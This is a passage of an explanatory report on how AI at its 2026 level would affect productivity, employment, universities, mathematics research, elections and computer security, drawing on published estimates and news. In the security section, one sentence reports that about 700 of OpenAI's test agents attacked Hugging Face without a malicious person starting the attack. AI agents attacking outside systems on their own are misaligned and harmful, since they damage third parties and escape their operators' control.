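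The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs describe the AI of 2023 or earlier. The 20% comes from ratings of what GPT-4 could do, and the 23% comes from a study of where automation with computer vision would be worth its cost. Cost is becoming a much smaller obstacle to automating office work that is mostly text, because the price of running a given model falls quickly.

The saving per task is harder to update. In the earlier example of a seven-hour task, AI saves only 2% of the expert's time if its success rate is 16%, as on the Remote Labor Index. The saving rises to 34% at a 48% success rate, roughly the best GDPval result when OpenAI introduced that test. Tawil reports that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals on 83% of GDPval's public tasks in March 2026, which would raise the saving to 69%. Real jobs include work like that in both tests, so 27% to 50% is a reasonable range for the saving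 on tasks where firms choose to use AI.

The table repeats Acemoglu's calculation with inputs that the 2026 evidence could support. The first column uses 20%, 30% and 50%, the values Korinek and colleagues use to cover the range of expert ratings. The second column is a guess at the level adoption would reach after ten to twenty years.

| Case | Tasks AI can help with | Share of those on which firms use it | Labour cost saved | Total productivity gain |
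|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Low | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 35% | 3.4% |
| High | 50% | 80% | 50% | 10.7% |

The middle case is the most plausible of the three new ones. The low case assumes that today's models save no more labour than the models in the early trials did. The high case assumes that AI halves the labour cost of two fifths of all work, which seems unlikely given how often it fails on long projects and scattered files. If GDP rises about twice as much as productivity, as in Acemoglu's estimates, the middle case makes the economy about 7% larger than it would otherwise be. That gain equals three to four years of ordinary growth and would be spread over ten or twenty years.

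All these gains are one-time increases in the level of output. If the middle case took 15 years, AI would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over that period and nothing afterwards. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects a similar path. In Cunningham's summary, AI's contribution to yearly growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032, and the total gain is 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The group assumes that AI affects 40% of GDP, that firms automate 23% of the exposed tasks and that the saving on those tasks eventually reaches 40%. Multiplying these three figures also gives 3.7%.

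### What the calculation leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important effects, above all those on research. If AI helps scientists and engineers find new ideas faster, productivity can keep rising even after all businesses have adopted it.

Korinek and colleagues assume that ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, so in their equations a permanent 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by only about a third of a per cent. If today's AI made all research 20% more productive for good, their equations roughly imply that productivity would be about 2% higher after 15 years and, after decades, about 6% higher.

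That is more than half of what the middle case gains from ordinary use, so the essay is right that research should be counted. But the 20% is an invented figure, and much research depends on laboratory work, clinical trials and building things, which AI at today's level would speed up very little. Korinek and colleagues find that AI's effect on research adds less than 1% to productivity by 2030 in all their scenarios, partly because four years is too short for the effect to build up.

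### Why other estimates are higher

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) applied Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got about ten times his result. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or nearly 7% over a decade.

The saving per task can't explain most of that gap. They cite a study that found workers with an AI assistant became 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive after three. A 25% gain means the same output takes a fifth less time, which is a smaller saving than Acemoglu's 27%. With his total saving of 14.4%, AI would have to affect about 47% of the economy to produce their result, instead of 4.6%. If that saving were twice as large, AI would still have to affect 24%. The estimates therefore probably differ mainly in how many tasks AI can help with and how many of those tasks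 firms will find worth automating.

Aghion and Bunel also made a second estimate by comparing AI with earlier technologies. AI adds 0.8 points a year if it matches the digital boom in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s. This comparison is less suitable if AI stays at today's level, because motors and computers improved enormously while people were learning to use them, and some of the measured gains came from those improvements.

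Data on how people use AI can give higher estimates. *AI Economics* (2026), a post on a personal blog, compares Acemoglu's 0.06 points a year with 0.7 to 1.8 points from Anthropic's data on the use of Claude, although both use the same framework. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate from conversations with Claude that implies tasks take a fifth of their usual time with AI. Such data may overstate the gains, because people probably bring AI the tasks it suits best, and a conversation doesn't show how long they spend checking the answer. In their own scenarios, Korinek and colleagues use gains about a quarter as large as that estimate on a logarithmic scale, in line with field trials.

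Haskel and Corrado find that estimates from studies of this kind range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. They estimate AI's contribution from growth in investment in software, data and research, rather than by adding up its effects on individual tasks. Their central estimate is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to an abstract published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. These figures depend on recent investment trends continuing, which they might not if AI stopped improving.

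### The Anthropic Institute's model

In a model published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues also try to estimate who loses a job and how long they take to find another, which a productivity estimate doesn't show. Anthropic sells the technology the researchers study, and it can benefit from forecasts of large gains, which attract customers, and of mild job losses, which reassure governments. The paper carries a notice that its views are not necessarily the company's. It lists all the model's inputs, and anyone can change them in an online tool.

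AI enters the model through the share of tasks it can help with (m), the share of those on which people use it (d) and the gain per task on a logarithmic scale (a). With labour earning 60% of income, the productivity gain is roughly

0.6 × m × d × a.

For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues set m at 0.14 and d at 0.10 in every scenario, and a at 0.30 to 0.45 depending on the scenario. This gives a gain of only about 0.25% to 0.4%, which would be almost impossible to see in national statistics. The value of m is deliberately cautious, since it comes from Claude's use in late 2025 and gives half weight to tasks on which AI only assists.

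In the "modest" scenario, m and d both reach 0.20 by the start of 2030, while a stays at 0.30. The other two scenarios raise all three:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
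| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is the closest to AI staying at today's level, because AI gets no better at the tasks it does. The rise in m could come from people finding new uses for existing models. Productivity rises by 0.7%, and firms respond by increasing their capital by 2.3%, which accounts for the rest of the 1.6% gain in GDP.

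Workers lose cognitive jobs in the model because different kinds of work complement each other. When contract reviews get cheaper, clients buy somewhat more of them, but not enough to keep every reviewer busy. Some reviewers have to look for work in other occupations, such as construction or care, and unemployment rises while they search. The modest scenario makes three assumptions, all milder than in the other scenarios: AI does half of its tasks alone and helps a person with the other half, one new task for people appears for every two that AI takes over, and changing occupation is no harder than usual.

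The modest scenario ends in 2030, long before adaptation would be complete. A rough extension uses the middle case from the earlier table, in which firms end up using AI for 18% of all work. If AI does half of that work alone and new tasks replace half of what it takes over, people lose about 4.5% of all work, equal to 7% of cognitive work. Spread over 15 years, that is about 0.5% of cognitive jobs a year. In normal times, about 0.8% of cognitive workers become unemployed each month, or about 10% a year, so the extra losses would be hard to notice in any one year.

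In the high case, if firms used AI for 40% of all work, people would lose more than a third of cognitive work under the substantial scenario's assumptions about automation and new tasks. That is well above Patel's ceiling, but the losses would still come at only about 2.4% a year. Unemployment rises so much in the extreme scenario because its total loss, though smaller, happens in less than four years. These calculations count lost work as lost jobs, although employers can also shorten hours or find other work for the same people.

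A larger economy also doesn't guarantee higher pay. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI is as capable, productive and widely used as in the substantial scenario, but mostly replaces people, creates no new tasks and is held back by a shortage of capital. GDP still rises by 7.2%, while workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Technology that is just good enough to replace someone but saves little money is especially likely to have this effect, and AI would stay at that level in many jobs if it stopped improving.

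The model leaves out recessions and financial crises, which matter a lot here. Technology companies are investing heavily in data centres, partly because investors expect much better AI. If progress visibly stopped, that investment could fall sharply, and people in construction, chip making and finance could lose their jobs. In the first year or two, the slump could well raise unemployment more than AI itself did.

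### What economists expect if progress is slow

Karger and colleagues asked economists what would happen under slow progress, the least advanced of the three AI scenarios in their survey. AI still improves in that scenario, but the best models may already have reached the level it describes for software, so the answers are a useful guide to what would happen if AI stayed at today's level.

The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.0% a year from 2025 to 2029 under slow progress, compared with 3.3% under rapid progress. Growth had averaged 2.4% in the preceding five years, and most official and private forecasts for the period were close to 2%. The economists therefore expected slow AI progress to add little or nothing to growth that anyone could see. Their other median forecasts were similarly undramatic:

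| Measure | Starting value | Slow, 2030 | Slow, 2050 | Rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | About 4% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours that involve generative AI | 3.35% | 8.0% | 25.0% | 62.0% |

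Much of the fall in the share of adults who work is due to the ageing of the American population, not AI. Karger and colleagues treat the slow scenario as roughly what would happen without AI displacing workers. The expected rise in unemployment to 5% isn't evidence of an AI effect either, since the economists gave the same figure for 2030 under moderate progress.

The calculations above can be checked against the forecast that AI will be involved in a quarter of all work hours by 2050, somewhat more than the 18% of work in the middle case. With the middle case's savings, that would raise productivity by nearly 5% over about 25 years, or 0.2 points a year. Widespread use of AI is therefore compatible with almost unchanged growth.

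### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham concludes from the published forecasts that experts disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about its current impact, how fast it will spread or how well it can replace people. If he is right, assuming that AI stays at today's level should remove most of the disagreement about growth.

Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They use the law of total variance, which splits the uncertainty about growth, G, into two parts. With S standing for the scenario,

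Var(G) = E[Var(G | S)] + Var(E[G | S]).

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the scenario is known. The second comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. Each part then splits again, into economists' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another. For GDP growth up to 2030, the shares are:

| | Scenario known | Which scenario happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
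| Disagreement between economists | 16.1% | 0.3% |

Economists' disagreement about growth within a given scenario contributes about 50 times as much as their disagreement about which scenario is coming. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within a scenario contributes 39.7% and disagreement about which scenario is coming contributes 0.2%.

This result has several weaknesses. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for the calculation, so it doesn't capture disagreement about which of those two will happen. Each scenario also covers a wide range of abilities, so two economists who both expect "rapid" progress may be imagining very different abilities. Forecasts within a scenario also differ for reasons unrelated to AI, such as trade wars, immigration and climate change, which economists mentioned in their written explanations. Part of the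 16.1% is therefore ordinary disagreement about the American economy.

The two studies also cover different people. Cunningham's list runs from Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to about 30 from an Epoch AI model, and the highest forecasts assume that AI will automate nearly all work. Few of the surveyed economists expected anything like that. Cunningham is probably right about the gap between cautious economists and people who expect explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues about the gaps among economists.

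A freeze would therefore rule out the most extreme growth forecasts, but most of the economists' uncertainty would remain. Ruling out rapid progress reduced the standard deviation of the survey's growth forecasts only from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points.

### What the labour market shows so far

Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers had almost stopped adding jobs and payrolls fell by 6,000, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. An unemployment rate this low rules out mass unemployment from AI so far, but it is little guide to what comes next, because the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios in the model of Korinek and colleagues barely differ until the end of 2027. Unemployment figures also leave out people who have given up looking for work.

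The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US report that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

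The 1.5 million missing jobs are about 1.5% of cognitive employment in the broad sense. If AI had caused the whole gap, its effect would already be three times the job loss in the modest scenario for 2030. But the timing makes that unlikely. The decline began a month after GPT-4 came out, and more than a year later generative AI still played a part in at most 3.5% of work hours. Higher interest rates and the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 better explain the early part of the gap, though AI could have contributed more since then.

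The strongest evidence of an AI effect on employment concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, of Stanford University, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed work after generative AI became widespread. In the November 2025 version of their study, the relative decline is 16%, according to Tawil. If employment in the comparison group grew by 5%, a 16% relative decline would mean that employment in the exposed group fell by about 12%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations changed little. Karger and colleagues note that wages in the exposed jobs rose, which is consistent with firms relying on fewer, more experienced people.

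Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not closely linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the decline should be steeper at firms that use it. The Danish result seriously weakens the simplest version of the AI explanation, but AI could still be responsible if firms without it lose business to firms that have it, or if managers stop hiring beginners because of what they expect AI to do. Some other change, such as weaker demand in the same industries, may instead have hurt young workers in both countries.

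Two other studies that Karger and colleagues cite also find limited effects. Davis (2026) reports that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022 but that wages there have not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) find that the mix of occupations has stayed broadly stable.

All four studies mostly measure models weaker than today's, and much less use of AI than there would eventually be if it stayed at today's level. If AI did cause part of the decline among young workers, that decline could continue for years after AI stopped improving, as more firms learned to do without beginners. Those firms would eventually run short of experienced staff, because today's models can't replace senior workers and fewer beginners would have gained the experience to fill those jobs. They would then have to start training young people again or pay much more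 for experienced workers.

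## What else would change if AI stayed at today's level?

Universities, journals, election regulators and software makers still follow rules from a time when an essay, a proof, a campaign film or a search for security flaws took people a lot of work. Today's AI already greatly reduces that work. Even if AI stopped improving, these institutions would have to adapt, as firms would.

Some of the disruption is a *passing mismatch* between an old rule and a new tool, which ends once someone changes the rule. Some is a *lasting change* that no new rule can reverse. Some is a *growing harm*, which gets worse as more people use AI, even if the AI stays the same. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, the mathematician Terence Tao compares AI to the car. Cars clogged streets built for people and horses. New roads made fast travel possible but also brought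 sprawl, congestion and pollution.

| Institution | Passing mismatch | Lasting change | Growing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Grades still depend on essays written at home | An unsupervised essay no longer shows what a student can do | Students practise less |
| Research | Journals receive more papers than referees can check | A solved problem no longer shows how good a researcher is | More results that nobody understands |
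| Elections | Most AI-made campaign videos have no label | Video is weaker evidence that something happened | More misleading material |
| Computer security | Old software has flaws that AI can find | Finding flaws stays cheap | More attackers get capable tools |

### Education

Many courses grade students on work they are meant to write alone, which measures a student's ability only if the student did the work. Nobody knows how many students now hand in AI's work. Kumar (2026), in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, cites the largest study so far, which put the rate of AI cheating at 9%. But its data are from spring 2024, when AI's essays were often shallow and full of errors, and Kumar, who teaches at a university, argues that the figure is no longer very informative. In Willard (2026), *In the age of AI, handwritten assignments and oral exams*, a student at the University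 at Albany describes friends who have AI write a whole essay and then edit it until a detection program classifies it as human writing.

Universities have begun to change how they test students. GMAC's *AI weakens written assessments, driving a return to live exams* (2026) draws on interviews with the deans of ten European business schools. Nova SBE, in Portugal, gives students more time to defend their theses aloud, and its dean says a thesis written by AI would be obvious within 30 seconds. HEC Paris sets "machine off" tests with pen and paper to check basic knowledge, and "machine on" exercises to check how well students use AI. Separate tests make sense because an essay written with AI's help reflects both the student's knowledge and their skill with AI.

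The new tests have problems too. Hurst warns that oral exams will penalise students who stammer if examiners mark fluency instead of understanding (*In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence*, 2026). Wright and Ji say universities may reward confident speakers without teaching anyone to speak (*AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, 2026). England's regulator wants assessment that AI can't undermine, but one provost says a return to in-person exams would be a poor test of students' skills (*Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Oral exams also take time. At 20 minutes per student, one examiner would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to test 300 students.

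These costs look manageable, so grades could become reliable again within a few years. Unsupervised essays would remain unreliable as tests, because today's AI already writes well enough to pass. Universities could still set long essays as practice, but students would have to want to write them themselves. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, quotes a once motivated student who no longer feels like making an effort now that AI can do everything from a prompt. The dean of Vlerick Business School warns of "cognitive surrender", in which students hand over their thinking to AI and lose basic skills. So far these are teachers' impressions, which don't show how common the problem is.

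AI may also be changing what students choose to study. Enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at American four-year colleges in autumn 2026 and by 10.4% in graduate programmes, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Engineering enrolment grew by more than 6%, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026), so students aren't avoiding technical subjects in general. The same article reports that 7% of recent computer science graduates were unemployed in 2024, about three percentage points above the overall rate. The enrolment figures are preliminary and come from 46% of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse.

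AI is probably not the only cause of the fall in computer science enrolment. Rembert (2026), in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, reports that enrolment fell over two years by 18.4% in undergraduate programmes and 27.1% in graduate ones. Together with this year's figures, these imply that graduate enrolment fell by about 19% in 2025, when new enrolment of foreign students fell by 17%. Immigration policy may therefore explain much of the graduate decline. Undergraduate enrolment fell by only about 7% in 2025 and then faster in 2026, which is more consistent with worries about AI and jobs.

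Students who began a degree in 2026 will graduate in about 2030, so they had to guess what AI would be able to do by then. If AI stopped improving now, some of them would have avoided computer science because they feared AI systems that were never built. Employers might then run short of programmers, and enrolment would recover. But if today's AI is enough to permanently reduce the need for junior programmers, the lower enrolment would be about right.

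### Research

Mathematics has changed faster than any other field of research. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's AI model Claude announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. The proof is about 250,000 pages long and will take mathematicians a long time to check. A month earlier, OpenAI had released 722 papers with results from an internal model, but it has since retracted some because of mistakes (Nautilus, *From Solving to “Digesting”*, 2026). Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour. They conclude that mathematicians couldn't return to their old ways of working even if AI progress stopped today.

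Journals depend on referees, experts who check a paper before publication. AI has made papers quick to write, but referees still need a long time to read them, and AI-written papers are flooding editorial boards, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*. Gusev and Bernal Neira had the same trouble with their own work, because within weeks their AI agents produced more research than the two could review in months. They cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The other 54% keep at least three quarters of the time they save.

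In mathematics, computers can take over much of the checking. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, and another 17 to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Weeks later, mathematicians were still reading the 166-page report. Computer checking also helped with Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres. Referees could not fully certify it after years of work, so he looked for a way to have a computer check it, as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts. People still have to confirm that the computer's version states the theorem they care about. Laboratory sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so their referees would take longer to catch up.

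Mathematicians can have a verified proof and still have no understanding of why the theorem is true. This is the main complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems was only ever a means to understanding. They also argue that AI companies' race to solve these problems harms the field, because companies rush to announce results without taking time to explain them carefully or credit earlier work. Students also lose problems that would have taught them to do research.

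Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding matters for a practical reason. People who don't understand a subject can't work out which question they need answered, so they can't simply request the answers they want. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and he expects them to learn to interpret AI's proofs too. A halt in AI progress would make his prediction more likely, because AI would gradually run out of famous problems it could solve and mathematicians could work through the backlog of its proofs.

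Mathematicians also disagree about who should get credit. OpenAI listed only itself as the author of a paper on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős, and one of its researchers defended this by saying that the whole company had contributed. Most publishers don't accept AI tools as authors, because a tool can't take responsibility for a paper (Computational Complexity, *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026). A company can, but readers can't tell from its name who had the ideas. OpenAI's August press release on another result left out two recent papers that had brought people close to a solution, according to a critic in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The critic accepted that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper itself.

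Disclosure is easier to fix. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, asks researchers to state how they used AI, and Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to require it. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read 152 new papers in two fields in September. Of these, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, 14 reported no use or only minor use, and 85 had no statement. The share that used AI for the mathematics could therefore be from 35% to 91%. The publisher Springer plans to require disclosure by the end of 2026.

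A list of publications has lost some of its value, and no disclosure rule can restore it. Universities have long hired mathematicians largely for the theorems they proved, and AI can now solve many of the problems that supervisors used to give doctoral students. Etingof and Gerovitch propose judging candidates by talks, discussions and oral exams instead, much as universities are starting to do with students. The change is hardest on people in the middle of their training. Tao says some young mathematicians may lose years of work (Bumiller, *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*).

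Falling prices would add to the pressure on journals even if AI got no better. Today only a few companies can afford to run AI on the scale of the Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematician Vamsi Pritham Pingali told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month.

### Elections and public information

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to a count Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*. That is more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran about 90% of the ads. If their opponents adopted the same methods, the number of such ads could nearly double even if AI didn't improve.

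Some of these ads use AI in place of stock footage, while others show real people saying things they never said. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them didn't disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true share of undisclosed AI videos is probably higher, because researchers are more likely to miss a convincing video if it has no label.

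The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments showing that AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. This suggests that AI's main advantage in politics is its low cost. But campaigns still have to pay for airtime, which AI doesn't make cheaper. Voters also ignore much of what they see, whereas participants in an experiment read what researchers give them. The spending figures show that campaigns find AI useful, but not that it changed any election result.

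Lawmakers could require labels on AI-made content before the next election, and regulators could make registered campaigns comply, but anonymous accounts and foreign groups would have little reason to. Viewers also couldn't tell from a label whether AI made a harmless background or a false confession. Even with good labels, voters could no longer trust a video just because it looks real, and politicians could dismiss real recordings as fakes. News organisations can check where a recording came from, but a video can spread much faster than they can check it.

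### Computer security

AI that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Firefox's developers, for example, can fix the flaws that OpenAI's restricted security model found in their browser. But Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in real attacks. Some attacks don't start with a malicious person. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 700 agents took part when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face.

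Attackers may need only one flaw, while defenders have to repair many and install the repairs on every affected machine. Whether defenders can catch up depends on how fast they work and whether AI keeps finding new kinds of flaw. Suppose an organisation's software has 1,000 flaws that today's AI can find. Each month, its staff repair 10% of the remaining flaws, and new code adds another 20. If AI stays the same, the number of unrepaired flaws falls to about 430 after a year and eventually to 200. If a better model arrives every six months and finds 500 more, the number eventually varies between about 770 and 1,270.

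These figures are invented, but they show why a halt in AI progress would help organisations that maintain their software well much more than it would help others. If the same organisation fixed 2% of its flaws a month, it would still have 1,000 flaws years later, because new ones would replace those it fixed. Many old machines in hospitals and factories are worse off, since nobody updates them. AI can also speed up repairs. The AI-assisted rewrite of Bun, for example, removed far more faults than it introduced.

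For now, AI companies give defenders a head start by offering their strongest security models only to approved customers. That advantage would shrink if the best models stopped improving, because other developers would catch up. The Government Office for Science expects many capabilities behind the frontier to become widely available, and some developers publish models that anyone can run and modify. Once those models matched today's best, attackers could use them without the safeguards.

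### Would a plateau give institutions time to catch up?

Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that institutions change over years while AI models improve over months, so by the time a new curriculum or review policy takes effect, the models it was designed for are out of date. A university might need three years to reform its exams. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon would double ten times in that time, to about 1,000 times its original length. If AI stayed at today's level, the new exams would still suit the AI that students were using.

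Research on AI's effects would catch up too. The study Kumar cites appeared in 2026 with data from 2024, which is a serious weakness only because AI has improved so much since. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in poor rules, while those that wait for proof leave people exposed to harm. A plateau would ease this dilemma because evidence would stay relevant for longer. Some institutions are already adapting quickly. Springer's rule on AI statements and the return of oral exams show that a publisher or a university can act without waiting for everyone else.

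The Government Office for Science warns that AI could cause serious harm without becoming much more capable, for example through cyberattacks or people's dependence on it. AI use could also spread much further. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people used AI weekly at the start of 2026. More than half the population used it in some countries, but probably less than 10% did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If use in a country rose from 10% to 50% of the population, five times as many people would be exposed to scams, bad advice or loss of skills through AI, even if the risk to each user stayed the same.

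Depending on AI could also make it harder to adapt later. A school can bring back handwritten exams in a year, but it would need much longer to replace teachers who never learned to write or calculate without AI. Institutions might face less pressure to reform if AI were no longer in the news.

Extra time would therefore help most where one organisation can fix the problem itself, as with exams, journal rules and well-maintained software. It would help less in elections, where each campaign has a reason to use whatever works and no single body controls what people post. It could make dependence on AI worse if schools and employers did nothing to keep people in practice. The evidence that institutions can adapt is stronger than the evidence of widespread dependence, which is still mostly teachers' reports and expert warnings.
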